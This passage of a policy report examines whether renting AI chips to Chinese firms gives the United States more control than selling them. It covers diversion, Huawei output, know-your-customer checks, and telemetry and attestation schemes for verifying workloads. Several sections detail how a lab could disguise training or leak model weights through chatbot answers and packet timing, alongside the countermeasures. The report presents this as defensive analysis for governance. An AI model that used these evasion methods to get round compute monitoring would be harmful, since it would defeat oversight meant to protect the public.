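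Renting probably prevents chip diversion at some hosts but may not at others. Smugglers would find it much harder to remove chips from a large American cloud company's own building than from a small foreign host. Megaspeed, which is suspected of diverting chips, also rented out computing power.

A customer can also pass on computing power without moving a chip, by reselling its rented time or renting through a shell company. Tan writes that at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities have sought restricted American technology through foreign cloud services. BIS already struggles to police hardware exports, so most of the checking would fall to the cloud companies, which would lose revenue by turning customers away.

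Rental prevents some military uses. Tan notes that autonomous weapons and real-time battlefield decisions may need chips on the spot, which a cluster in another country cannot provide. But renting abroad also frees chips at home. Heim and Egan warned that Chinese developers might send many small jobs to foreign clouds and keep their own chips for training. The developers could also lend the freed chips to a military laboratory that no American cloud provider would accept as a customer. The provider's customer checks would find nothing wrong, because its actual customer would be, for example, an online shop running its search engine. Only a limit on Chinese companies' total rentals would address this, which is one reason Heim and Egan wanted the government to track cloud use by region every six months, including use by customers below the threshold.

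### Who earns the money

Under the rental plan, Nvidia sells a chip to an American cloud company, which then earns additional revenue by renting it to a Chinese company. Public prices suggest that the rent is substantial. Tencent's reported contract in Japan came to $80,000 a chip, while Epoch AI puts the price of a B300, a similar Blackwell chip, at about $40,000. Much of the difference is not profit, because the rent also has to cover the building, electricity, servers and networking.

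However, Tencent pays its rent to a Japanese company. The United States gets both payments only when the host is American, and the best-documented rentals have been from foreign hosts.

Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) argues that selling into the Chinese market helps keep America ahead in AI. Renting would bring Nvidia as much income if Chinese companies rented as much as they would otherwise buy. They would probably rent less, because some work is too sensitive to send abroad. Still, the fall in B300 rents after the remote-access rule shows that the demand is real. It is less clear how much of that demand is extra income for Nvidia, because in a shortage it could have sold the same chips to someone else.

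### Renewals and long contracts

RAND contrasts cloud contracts, which can be renegotiated at every renewal, with purchased chips, which a buyer replaces only every three to four years. As it stands, this is the weakest premise in the case for renting. Tan reports that Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's new capacity in contracts of five to seven years. Tenants on those terms would renew less often than buyers would replace their chips.

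The host and its customer negotiate the renewal of a rental contract. A host in Malaysia wants to keep its customer and has no reason of its own to ask for concessions on American security. The US government could join the negotiation by issuing licenses that expire every year, but that would make it even harder for hosts to borrow against contracts with Chinese customers.

### How many chips can China make?

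The bargaining premise depends on a forecast of Chinese chip production, because a company that can easily switch to Chinese chips has little to fear from losing American ones. No such forecast is needed to judge whether a host can close an account, identify a customer, keep chips in its building or earn rent.

Epoch AI's *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026) estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Huawei's most powerful chip, the Ascend 950, does about half as many 8-bit operations a second as Nvidia's H100. Huawei's estimated output for the year is equivalent to 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. The upper end of Epoch's uncertainty range is 6%.

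Estimates of Huawei's chip production are disputed. According to AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (2026), the Trump administration thought Huawei could make only 200,000 chips in 2025, a quarter of what Epoch and SemiAnalysis estimate. But Epoch's figure for 2026 matches the shipments Huawei expects, according to a Wall Street Journal report.

The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips use Chinese-made stacks. Another 750,000 have slower memory, which suits them mainly to processing the user's input before the model generates an answer. The remaining 510,000 or so rely on foreign stacks that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled, and Epoch expects the stockpile to run out this year. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei might still make no more than about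 a million H100-equivalents in 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output.

In September 2026, Huawei moved up the release of the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, by nine months, according to Peddie (2026) in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*. Huawei also admitted that it could not make enough chips to meet demand. Its data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the AI computing capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data center, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

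If Chinese companies could no longer rent computing power, they would lose between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents, according to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026). The upper figure is a ceiling because it includes all the capacity that companies could commercially rent worldwide. King thinks the lower figure, which comes from reported deals, is probably closer. Huawei would need about nine months of its entire output at its 2026 rate to replace the lower amount, and its customers have already ordered more than it can supply.

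Chinese chips are also a poor substitute for Nvidia's in training AI models. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips with help from Huawei engineers, but it could not complete a run and went back to Nvidia chips.

There is good evidence that losing rented compute would hurt over the next year or two. For later years there are only forecasts. In Epoch's optimistic case for 2030, Chinese factories expand their memory production about eighteenfold and Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year. At that rate, Huawei could replace 670,000 in two or three weeks. Chinese demand would also have grown, so switching would be harder than this calculation suggests, but a lender or negotiator could not count on today's dependence lasting through a seven-year contract.

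### Would American supply slow Huawei down?

Brookings argues that cutting off American chips pushes China to improve its own, so supporters of chip sales see exports partly as a way to hold Huawei back. But Huawei is currently short of parts more than customers. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reports that Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026, and that Chinese factories can barely keep up. If Alibaba bought or rented more American chips this year, Huawei would probably sell the Ascend chips Alibaba no longer needed to another waiting company.

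Beijing protects Huawei's market as well. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* reports that Beijing told data center operators to get more than half of their chips from Chinese producers. Officials have also told AI companies to answer queries on Chinese chips, while considering American ones for advanced research. Under that policy, Chinese companies would keep using domestic chips and fill the gaps in domestic production with American supply.

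The argument for selling is stronger when it comes to software. Developers program Nvidia chips with the company's CUDA system, and the equivalent for Huawei's Ascend chips is much less mature. Epoch notes that when Chinese developers have to use Ascend chips, they find faults that Huawei can then fix. Access to Nvidia chips could slow those improvements. CNAS's *Selling AI Chips Won’t Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology* (2025) doubts that the effect would last, and Just Security points out that DeepSeek is already adapting its software to run models on Chinese chips, though it still depends on American ones for training. In any case, a Chinese company that rents Nvidia chips learns the same software as one that buys them, so this is no reason to prefer selling to renting.

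A more careful approach to selling would limit both the quality and the number of chips. The AI Frontiers proposal would allow sales only of chips about as good as China's own, and would keep total American compute at about eight or nine times China's. The current ratio is between 9 and 12 to 1. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, would stop sales whenever the ratio fell below 10 to 1.

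A cap based on a ratio is only as accurate as the estimates behind it. If officials set the cap too high one year, the extra chips sold keep working for several more, whereas a host can reduce a rental once it discovers the mistake. But rented chips would also have to count toward the ratio, because a rental narrows the American lead as much as a sale of the same size for as long as it lasts. If China has about 2 million H100-equivalents, as Epoch's smuggling estimate implies, a 10 to 1 lead falls to about 7.5 to 1 once the 670,000 rented ones count as Chinese.

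### Can the United States withdraw access more than once?

Tan, setting out the case against cloud controls, writes that the government "can pull this lever only once". If it cuts off access early, Chinese companies lose some compute, Beijing speeds up its chip program, and the United States has less leverage later, when the danger is greater. Heim and Egan gave similar reasons in 2023 for not restricting most customers.

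BIS can legally revoke an export license in March and grant another in June, but customers may not come back. After the Commerce Department blocked the H20 in April 2025 and reversed itself in July, Chinese authorities told companies not to buy the chip, and Nvidia never resumed sales, according to Brookings' *Ball game's over*. But when the stronger H200 became available, Chinese companies reportedly ordered more than two million. Companies seem willing to return for a good enough product if their government lets them.

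China can also retaliate by restricting its own exports if the United States cuts off cloud access. When the United States extended its export controls to Chinese-owned subsidiaries in 2025, China imposed sweeping limits on rare earth exports, and both sides then backed down. China controls 93% of world magnet manufacturing, on which American arms makers depend. A threat to cut off cloud access would have to be worth the risk of similar retaliation.

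Allowing both chip sales and rentals also weakens each as a bargaining tool for the United States. A Chinese company that can rent Blackwell chips in Japan has less reason to make concessions for permission to buy older ones. Tan notes that closing the rental market would make licenses to buy chips more valuable.

BIS has now restricted large rentals abroad, so it can no longer threaten to cut them off, but it can offer licenses for them. That may be the easier position to bargain from, because a company that wants a license has to agree to the terms before it gets any compute.

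### American soil or a third country?

RAND gives Amazon and Microsoft as examples of hosts. Both have data centers in the United States and abroad, and the location of the chips affects how much control the United States has.

A company that hosts the chips in Virginia is subject to American courts and has no other government to appeal to. But the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) itself can do little there unless Congress passes the Remote Access Security Act.

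In a third country, BIS can already act through the conditions on chip exports, but it depends on a foreign company to carry them out. The host government may also object. Tan expects Southeast Asian countries to resent both the lost income and the extension of American authority over buildings on their soil. If the conditions became too burdensome, hosts might eventually turn to Chinese chips, although China has few to spare now.

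American cloud companies operating abroad offer a middle option. They are investing more than $21 billion in AI infrastructure in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. Washington can give orders to the parent company, while the local government has authority over the site and keeps some of the economic benefit. The United States would have more control over computing power rented to a Chinese tenant in Southeast Asia if the host were an American company rather than a local one.

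The reported deals suggest that Chinese companies prefer to rent in third countries, although far less is known about what they rent in the United States. Tan suggests that they probably want to avoid American surveillance. Convenience may also matter. Heim and Egan mention data laws and the shorter delays from a nearby data center. But a few hundredths of a second make no difference to a training run that takes months, so delay is a poor explanation for training in Malaysia instead of Virginia.

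The remote-access rule will test the preference for renting. In May 2026 Tan predicted that restricting only foreign data centers would encourage Chinese companies to rent in the United States, and the law now takes roughly that approach. If Tencent or ByteDance moves its next large cluster to Virginia, the United States could try renting out computing power where it has the most control. If they wait for Huawei's chips instead, customers may be unwilling to accept the terms that make renting attractive to Washington.

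## What can a cloud provider learn about its customers and their work?

Renting out computing power gives the United States more control than selling chips only if the cloud provider knows who its customers are and what they are doing. The provider knows exactly how much computing power each customer rents because it bills them for it, but it has to investigate to find out who the customer really is. Learning what the customer is doing is harder still. Providers generally promise not to look at customers' code or data, so they have to judge from outward signs such as power use and network traffic.

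A host outside the United States may now need all of this information. The remote-access rule requires the host to trace a tenant's ultimate parent and count the tenant's compute, and the exemption for recommender systems depends on what the chips are computing.

### Checking who the customer is

Know-your-customer (KYC) checks come from banking, where governments use them against money laundering. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) adapts them for companies that rent out computing power. Under this scheme, a company that wanted a large amount of compute would give the provider proof of incorporation, its registered address and tax number, and the names of its directors. The provider would check these against government registries and ask what the compute was for.

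The host would then look for the company's "beneficial owners", the people who exercise substantial control over it or own at least 25%. Five investors with 20% each would all fall below the ownership threshold, but any of them who ran the company would still count. Under the remote-access rule, a host also has to trace parent companies.

Next, the host would screen all these names against government lists, such as the Entity List and the Treasury Department's list of sanctioned people and companies. A listed company's subsidiary may not appear on these lists by name. BIS extended its restrictions to many such subsidiaries in 2025 but suspended the change less than two months later during trade talks with China, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier. Egan and Heim also suggest warning signs that don't depend on a list, including funding from an unclear source, directors who work for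 research institutes in a country of concern, and large data transfers to or from such a country.

These checks take effort, so Egan and Heim would require them only above a compute threshold. They suggested starting at the amount used to train the leading models of 2023, such as GPT-4. The host would add up each customer's chip-hours, set warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold, and cut off anyone who reached it without passing the checks. They expected the threshold to affect only a handful of customers, because most use far less.

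The BIS threshold is much lower. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10^25 operations, which would take a customer with 757 H100s more than two years. Hosts that follow the remote-access rule therefore have to check many more customers than Egan and Heim had in mind.

The host would report to the Commerce Department any customers who matched a high-risk profile, and keep records of the large requests it granted or refused. It would also monitor customers for changes, such as a growing order or a pattern of use that didn't fit the stated purpose. If a customer broke the rules, the government could order the host to pause or end the service.

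### Shell companies and split orders

ChinaTalk pointed out that a customer that can pay for a very large training run can also pay for shell companies and false documents. Egan and Heim hoped that a new US register of beneficial owners would help, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, so it is of little use against American shell companies. A host can still ask where the money comes from, and a government team could investigate the few customers with very large orders.

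Customers can also divide an order among several hosts, much as money launderers make many small deposits to avoid a reporting limit. Hosts could catch some of this by comparing customer lists. Cryptographic methods let two companies find the names they have in common without revealing the rest, but this fails if a customer uses a different name with each company. American hosts would also want assurance that sharing this information didn't break antitrust law.

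*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues, 2024) argues that splitting a training run across hosts is impractical for the most advanced models. Each new generation needs about ten times as much compute as the last, so if the threshold were just above today's models, a customer training the next generation would have to find more than ten large hosts. The argument is weaker for smaller models, because three hosts that each stayed under the BIS threshold could together supply a cluster as large as the one that trained DeepSeek-V3.

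### What the bill shows

Suppose a host rents 1,000 H100s to a customer for 30 days, or 720,000 chip-hours. At full 16-bit speed, the chips could do 2.6 × 10^24 operations in that time. No 16-bit training run the customer completed on them could have used more than that, whatever the customer says about its work.

The ceiling doubles if the customer uses 8-bit numbers, and the bill doesn't show which format the customer used. Knowing the format wouldn't show whether the customer was training a model or running one, either. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) notes that developers have used 8-bit numbers to train large models as well as to run them.

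Billing records are hard to falsify because the host creates them. They are enough to apply the BIS threshold, but the host can learn less from them about the size of any one training run. Egan and Heim estimate that a developer's total computing use can be two to four times what the training itself takes, because of experiments along the way.

### Telling training from running

Training a model and running it leave different traces. In training, the chips produce an answer and then work backward from it to find how each weight affected the error, which takes about twice as much arithmetic as producing the answer. In a large training run, thousands of chips do this together for weeks at a nearly constant load. They exchange data with each other in regular patterns and send little to the internet. A chatbot service exchanges data with its users all the time, and its load rises and falls with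 demand.

Interviews with six cloud companies, reported in *Governing Through the Cloud*, indicated that hosts often already collect data on chip activity and network traffic to improve their service. The paper proposes that large customers declare what they plan to do, and that the host automatically check the declaration against these data. If the result was unclear, the host would ask further questions.

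Such checks have been highly accurate in published laboratory tests. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, recorded nine built-in sensor readings once a second, including power, temperature and memory use, during 1,404 runs on nine kinds of Nvidia chip. Their classifier separated training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. It missed about 1% of the training and wrongly flagged about 3% of everything else.

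When hidden training is rare, a 3% error rate can make most flags false. Suppose a host has 1,000 jobs that customers say are not training, and ten of them are. At these rates, the classifier would flag all ten, along with about 30 jobs that are not training, so three in four flags would be false. That is acceptable if a flag leads to a phone call, but such flags would be a poor basis for reporting a customer to the government. *Governing Through the Cloud* warns that even a 5% error rate may be too high for that purpose.

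Accuracy also falls when customers disguise their work. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier was right 92% of the time on average against kinds of disguise that were not in its training data. In the hardest case, where the customer knew how the classifier worked, it detected only 43% of disguised runs. It detected more than 99% when the training ran on several chips, but the largest machines in the study had eight chips, and a cluster of thousands may behave differently.

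Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, found that disguising a training workload slowed it by 28% to 69%. A customer paying by the hour would need 1.4 to 3.3 times as many chip-hours for the same work, and the host can count chip-hours.

None of this settles whether a provider can verify that a customer qualifies for the recommender exemption. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier detects training of any kind, so it could not tell a company training a recommender system from one training a chatbot. A study cited in *Governing Through the Cloud* comes closer. Its researchers sorted AI jobs among ten model designs with 95% accuracy, but they had run most of the jobs themselves, with more uniform software and fewer kinds of hardware than a commercial data center has. For now, a host that relies on the exemption depends largely on the customer's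 own account of what it is training.

The distinction between training and running a model may also stop being useful. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) gives several reasons, including that models now gain ability from extra computation while they answer. A developer can also use rented chips to have one model write millions of worked solutions, then train another model on the best of them. A classifier that labeled the first step "running" would be correct, but the provider would not learn from that label that the solutions were meant for training.

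### When the customer rents whole machines

A host normally keeps a layer of its own software, called a hypervisor, between the customer and the hardware. In a "bare metal" rental, the customer gets the whole machine and controls all the software on it, but the host still controls the network and the building. Large AI customers usually have machines to themselves, so bare metal is a realistic option for the deals that matter most to this report.

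Rahman and Tajdari assumed that a cloud customer could not alter the host's own software, but on bare metal the host runs little software on the machine. The chip's sensors still work, but the customer controls the software that relays their readings and could substitute false ones. A bare-metal host should therefore rely on measurements taken outside the machine.

Gargiulo and Kulp tested whether the electric current a chip draws shows what kind of work it is doing. They clamped a probe around the power cable of a single H200 and recorded the current for five seconds at a time while the chip trained or ran 17 language models or did other work. Their classifier used only the current to distinguish between training models, running them and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not seen before. The customer cannot fake this signal without changing what the chip does.

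The probe took 10 million readings a second. Accuracy fell only slightly when the researchers kept one reading in 256, but that is still about 39,000 a second, far more than data centers' electricity-management meters take. The experiment also covered only one chip. It is good evidence that a host could check bare-metal customers by adding equipment, but it does much less to show that existing meters would be enough.

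A bare-metal host can also see network traffic. Even if the content is encrypted, the host can tell which machines are exchanging data, and therefore how many are working on the same job.

### From the chip's owner to the final user

Computing power often passes through several companies before it reaches the customer, rather than coming directly from a single host as assumed so far. For example, an investment fund might own the chips and lease them to a data center operator in Malaysia. The operator might then sell a block of capacity to a reseller in Singapore, which rents it to a startup.

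| Company | What it knows | What it may not know |
|---|---|---|
| Chip owner | How many chips it bought and who leases them | Anyone who uses them after that |
| Data center operator | Power use, network traffic and whether the chips are still in the building | The reseller's customers |
| Reseller | Who signed the contract, who pays and how many chip-hours they use | The customer's real owners, and any measurements the operator keeps to itself |
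| Final user | Its own code, data and purpose | Little, but it has the least reason to tell |

The most damaging information gap is between the operator and the reseller. The operator may notice that 2,000 chips appear to be training a large model, but it knows only the reseller's name. The reseller knows the startup's name but may see only hours and payments. Unless they share what they know, nobody connects the training run with the startup. The startup may also have its own customers, which puts another step between the operator and the final user.

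Contracts can close part of this gap by requiring each reseller to identify its customers to the company it buys from. Someone then has to check that resellers comply, and governments may not know who the resellers are. When the Department of Commerce (2024) assessed a rule that would have covered foreign resellers of American cloud services, it could not estimate how many there were. Only the cloud companies had that information, and they treated it as confidential.

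### The customer-identification rule of 2024

That rule, which Commerce proposed in January 2024, would have required American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identities of foreign customers and those customers' beneficial owners (Miller & Chevalier, *Trade Compliance Flash*, 2024). The American companies would also have had to certify every year that their procedures were up to date.

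The proposal would have given cloud companies 15 days to report any foreign customer training a large model that could help with cyberattacks. According to ChinaTalk, the report would have included the amount of compute, the expected dates and the security around the model's weights. But the proposal did not set a clear technical threshold for such models, so a cloud company could not easily have known in advance which training runs to report.

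The Commerce Department could also have told providers to restrict a customer, or everyone in a country, over repeated malicious cyber activity. Providers would have had up to 180 days to comply, which is enough time for three training runs as long as DeepSeek-V3's.

The proposal seems to have lapsed without a formal decision. President Trump rescinded one of the two executive orders it rested on, Order 14110, in January 2025. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the online AI policy archive AGORA, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. A July 2026 summary of Commerce's regulatory agenda by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg does not list the rule as planned, completed or withdrawn. The summary covers only rules that affect trade, so the omission is suggestive but not conclusive.

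The loss matters most for rentals of chips inside the United States, which the remote-access rule does not appear to cover. The 2024 proposal would have covered them because it applied to American providers with foreign customers, wherever the chips were.

### What banks' experience suggests about enforcement

Egan and Heim recount that regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting requirements from 1972 to 1985, and few American banks complied. After the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985, reports from banks rose sharply, but customers also became more evasive.

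Cloud companies also stand to lose revenue from strict checks, but BIS can impose penalties large enough to outweigh that loss. In 2023 it fined the disk-drive maker Seagate $300 million for sales to Huawei. That case involved physical goods, which leave shipping records, whereas a cloud company that never asks who is behind an account leaves much less evidence.

BIS has few people to enforce its rules. Its fiscal year 2024 budget of $191 million had to cover licensing as well as enforcement, and in 2025 researchers at CNAS reported that a single export control officer was responsible for Southeast Asia and Australia. In early 2024, Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* described the Commerce office that handles technology-service transactions as "nascent", with relatively little enforcement activity. The remote-access rule has since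 given BIS a new class of license applications to review and more foreign data centers to watch.

In banking, a small agency gets companies to do most of the checking. Egan and Heim cite a 2024 federal budget of $229 million for FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that oversees the system. Financial institutions in the United States spent an estimated $40.7 billion on compliance in 2022, or nearly $180 for each dollar of FinCEN's 2024 budget.

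The results have been modest. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seize less than 1% of the money criminals launder through the financial system. This figure doesn't measure how much crime the checks deter, but it suggests that determined customers often get through. Formal procedures can also exist without being effective. TD Bank had a compliance program when it pleaded guilty in 2024 to failures that let criminals move hundreds of millions of dollars, and paid about $3 billion in penalties.

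Compute should be easier to police than money in one respect. A bank must pick out suspicious payments that take seconds from among millions of customers, while large clusters have few customers, contracts that run for months or years, and machines that stay in one place. Egan and Heim's idea of having a government team investigate individual companies is therefore practical for tenants with thousands of chips, though it would not be for bank accounts. They also suggest paying employees who report violations, which would help catch hosts that cheat deliberately.

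### Objections over cost and privacy

The 2024 proposal covered all foreign customers, including those who wanted only a small website. In 2023, a presidential advisory committee on telecommunications had criticized checks on that scale as ineffective against cyber threats, intrusive, and harmful to American cloud companies' competitiveness. Commerce estimated that the rule would affect between 25 and 1,837 firms, depending on how many resellers it covered. Nearly all the potential resellers were small businesses.

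Supporters of KYC for compute reply that checks should apply only to customers with very large orders. Those customers already negotiate with sales staff, who want to know whether the customer can pay. Commerce estimated that a manager would need about two weeks to draw up procedures and up to two more weeks for each update. That much work might matter to a small reseller, but it is trivial beside a contract like Tencent's. The reply is less convincing for companies just above the BIS threshold, since smaller hosts can also supply four or five racks of chips.

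The privacy objection is harder to answer. The 2024 proposal would have required cloud companies to report on their customers' training practices. ChinaTalk asked whether a French AI developer would want its American cloud company, often a direct competitor, to track what kinds of models it was building. A Chinese developer would have the same worry, and would also expect the information to reach the US government.

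*Governing Through the Cloud* suggests that cloud providers use only billing records and technical measurements, not customers' code or data, and report to the government only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. For customers in allied countries, the provider could report to the customer's own government instead. That would not work for Chinese customers, because the checks are meant to inform the US government.

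Measurements can also reveal more about a customer's work than they seem to. Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have used physical signals from chips to recover a model's design and even some of its weights. As a host's instruments get better at distinguishing training a model from running one, the customer has to trust the host more with whatever else the instruments detect. Some providers already offer confidential computing, which hides code and data from the host. A customer who used it could still satisfy a regulator if the chip supplied a signed statement about its software, and the host would need to see very little.

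## Can a chip prove what it is being used for?

A chip can prove its identity and which software it started with, but not yet what its user is computing. Researchers have worked out ways to check parts of that computation.

Suppose a Chinese lab wants to rent 1,000 H100s in Malaysia and says it will use them only to run its finished chatbot. The order is above the BIS threshold, so the host needs a license, and BIS might grant one on condition that the lab trains nothing there. Someone then has to verify the lab's claim, but the lab does not want that person to see its code, its users' messages or its model's weights.

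### How attestation works

Attestation begins in the factory, where the manufacturer burns a secret number, called a private key, into each chip. The chip uses this key to sign messages. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the signature came from that chip and that nobody has changed the message since. The private key is supposed to stay inside the chip, so no other machine should be able to produce the same signature.

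Each time the machine starts, the chip measures its firmware, the basic control software, before running it. The measurement is a hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if a single bit of the firmware changes. The chip stores the hash where software that loads later cannot overwrite it. Many chips also have secure boot, which blocks firmware that lacks an approved signature.

To test the chip, a verifier sends it a random number that nobody has used before. The chip puts this number in a report with its identity and its measurements, signs the report and sends it back. Without the fresh number, the lab could save an accurate report in January, load different software and send the old report in June.

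The verifier checks the signature, traces the key to the manufacturer's certificate and confirms that the random number is correct. It then compares the measurements with a list of expected values, such as the hash of each firmware version that Nvidia has approved. A mismatch shows that the software is different, but not what effect the difference has. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the H100 already has the main parts of this system: keys fused into the chip, a signed start-up, and reports that the server's main processor checks.

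### What the signature leaves out

If all 1,000 chips return valid reports, the verifier knows that 1,000 genuine H100s exist, that they started with approved firmware and that they were switched on when it requested the reports. This helps catch a host that has secretly sold some of them.

The report contains very little information about the chip's work. The firmware is the same whether the lab is training a model or running one. The measurements can extend to the programs the lab loads on top, but a standard AI software package can do both jobs, depending on the commands and data it receives. The report also describes the moment of start-up, so it would not show that someone had broken into the software an hour later. And nobody can send a challenge to a chip they don't know about, so a thousand valid reports are no evidence that the lab doesn't have another thousand chips elsewhere.

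### Confidential computing

Attestation is also part of confidential computing, which cloud customers mostly use to hide their work from the host. On its own, confidential computing makes a regulator's job harder, because the host can't look inside the machine even with permission.

But the same hardware can let two parties who distrust each other run a test together. They first agree on a program and read its code. Each then sends in encrypted data, which the hardware unlocks only for that program. A signature confirms that the result came from the agreed program. A verifier could use this to test a lab's model for dangerous abilities and receive only a pass or a fail. The UK AI Security Institute has tried a version of this with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, 2025).

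Scale used to be the main obstacle, but confidential computing on Nvidia's chips can now cover several chips at once. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still described it in April 2026 as unable to do so, a limit that would rule out nearly all serious AI work. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes protection for a whole rack of its Vera Rubin chips, the generation after Blackwell, with almost no loss of speed. The racks encrypt the data that passes between chips, and Microsoft and ten other cloud companies are adopting Nvidia's confidential computing, according to *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories*.

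A rack holds 72 chips, however, and a cluster the size of Tencent's in Japan would fill more than 200 racks. To vouch for a job that large, a verifier has to combine reports from every rack and check that no unprotected machine has joined. Baker and colleagues suggest that each chip check its neighbors' credentials before exchanging data with them.

### Certificates for each job

Baker and colleagues separate checking declared work from searching for undeclared work. For declared work, the verifier has to establish that each job happened as the lab described it and obeyed the rules. The verifier also has to establish that the lab did nothing else, either on its declared chips or on hidden ones. A lab that wants to cheat will exploit the weakest of these four checks, so strengthening the other three does little good.

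A license for a single rented cluster avoids the hardest of the four. The lab in Malaysia's promise covers 1,000 chips in one building, so the verifier doesn't have to search China for secret data centers to check that the lab has kept it.

For the rest, Baker and colleagues propose workload certificates, which are signed records of individual jobs. When the lab loads a job, it labels the job as training or running and states where in memory the weights and data will be. System software that the lab cannot remove checks these labels against what the chip does. The chip then signs a record that links the result to hashes of the code, the model and the data. For the chatbot, a certificate would confirm that a given model produced a given answer from a given message. Developers have already released a limited version as open-source software.

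Nobody has solved the problem of checking the labels. The lab could train a model in secret and encode its weights in ordinary-looking chatbot answers, so the software cannot rely on how the output looks. It has to check for signs of training inside the cluster, such as chips pooling their adjustments to the weights after each batch, but the lab can write its code to hide those signs.

The lab could also delete a certificate. One remedy is a counter in the chip that only goes up. If it stands at 5,000 and the lab hands over 4,990 certificates, ten are missing. The verifier can also add up the time the certificates cover. A thousand chips provide 720,000 chip-hours in 30 days, so certificates that cover 500,000 leave 220,000 unaccounted for. A stricter design would slow down any chip whose certificates had not reached the verifier.

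If BIS licensed a training run, for example on drug data, the verifier would have another option that relies less on the chips. Developers save copies of a model as training proceeds. The verifier could choose two neighboring copies at random, repeat the training between them on its own machines, and check whether the resulting weights roughly match the later copy. Baker and colleagues point out that a lab could cheat by submitting "training" code that merely copies in weights prepared earlier, so the verifier would also have to examine the code. Some of the best defenses also require the lab to feed in its data in a random order. That is impossible when the model generates its own training data as it goes, which is now a common way to train.

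### Fingerprinting what enters and leaves

Another approach is to record all the data that enters or leaves the cluster. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, have designed a device that would sit on every cable between the cluster and the outside world. It would hash the data and send only the hashes to the verifier, while the lab keeps the original data.

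Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random. The lab has to send the matching messages and answers to a secure facility, which runs the declared model on the messages and hashes its answers. If the new hashes match the old ones, the cluster sent out what the lab said it did. The verifier never reads the messages, but it could guess a very short answer by hashing every likely word and comparing the results. To prevent this, the device should hash at least ten or so word fragments together.

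The lab might also try to send secrets without changing the content of its traffic. It could, for instance, vary the gaps between packets, which the device prevents by releasing packets on a fixed schedule. It could also hide secrets in packet header fields that normally hold arbitrary numbers, so the device overwrites those fields with random numbers. To generate these, each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two, so neither side can control the result.

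Glass splitters in the optical cables give each side a copy of the signal, so neither has to trust the other's electronics. The lab can confirm that only hashes reach the verifier, and the verifier can confirm that the lab has not altered them.

The evidence for this design so far consists of calculations and a software simulation, which handled about 39 million bits a second. A typical link at the edge of a data center carries 100 billion, roughly 2,500 times as many. Closing that gap seems feasible, because stock exchanges already use similar equipment at such speeds, and other researchers have built devices that clean up traffic at 100 billion bits a second. Storage should not be a problem either. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 100,000 chips would produce at most 1,260 million gigabytes of records a year, which would fit on about €22.5 million worth of hard drives, less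 than 1% of the cost of such a data center.

The design makes more demanding assumptions. It covers a cluster that answers users' queries, and it works only if all data leaving the building passes through the device. Someone has to watch the site continuously for hidden radios, extra cables and people carrying out drives.

### Testing the claim about the chatbot

Suppose the verifier installs this device at the Malaysian data center. The lab registers its chatbot model, and the 1,000 chips attest to their identity and firmware. After three months the verifier draws 3,200 records at random and has the facility reproduce them.

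If one record in 1,000 were false, 3,200 checks would have about a 96% chance (1 − 0.999^3200) of catching at least one. The number of checks needed does not depend on how busy the chatbot is. If only one record in 100,000 were false, the same checks would catch the lab about 3% of the time, but that few false records could carry very little out of the building.

A clean result shows that the chatbot's answers were genuine, but not what the chips did the rest of the time. Cankaya and colleagues assume that a chip of the H100's generation can produce about 2,000 word fragments a second, so the 1,000-chip cluster could produce 2 million. If the records show an average of 1.2 million, 40% of the capacity is unexplained. Over 90 days, that comes to 864,000 chip-hours, nearly a third of what DeepSeek needed to train V3.

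A drop in the lab's activity at night may simply mean that its users are asleep. To rule out prohibited use, the verifier would need the host's readings of power use and network traffic inside the building.

If the lab trained a model in the spare hours, it would still have to get the weights out, and the best remaining route is through the chatbot's answers. Chips round numbers slightly differently when they add them in a different order, so a rerun does not always reproduce an answer exactly, and the facility has to tolerate small differences. A lab could use that tolerance to hide about a tenth of a bit in each word fragment. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a cluster of 200,000 chips at full load could leak a 1,000-gigabyte model in under three days.

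The Malaysian cluster is much smaller. At 1.2 million fragments a second, it could leak about 15,000 bytes a second, so leaking the same model would take more than two years. The method therefore suits modest licensed rentals better than the largest clusters, at least until reruns become exact. DeepSeek has published software that makes its models' answers exactly repeatable, reportedly with little loss of speed.

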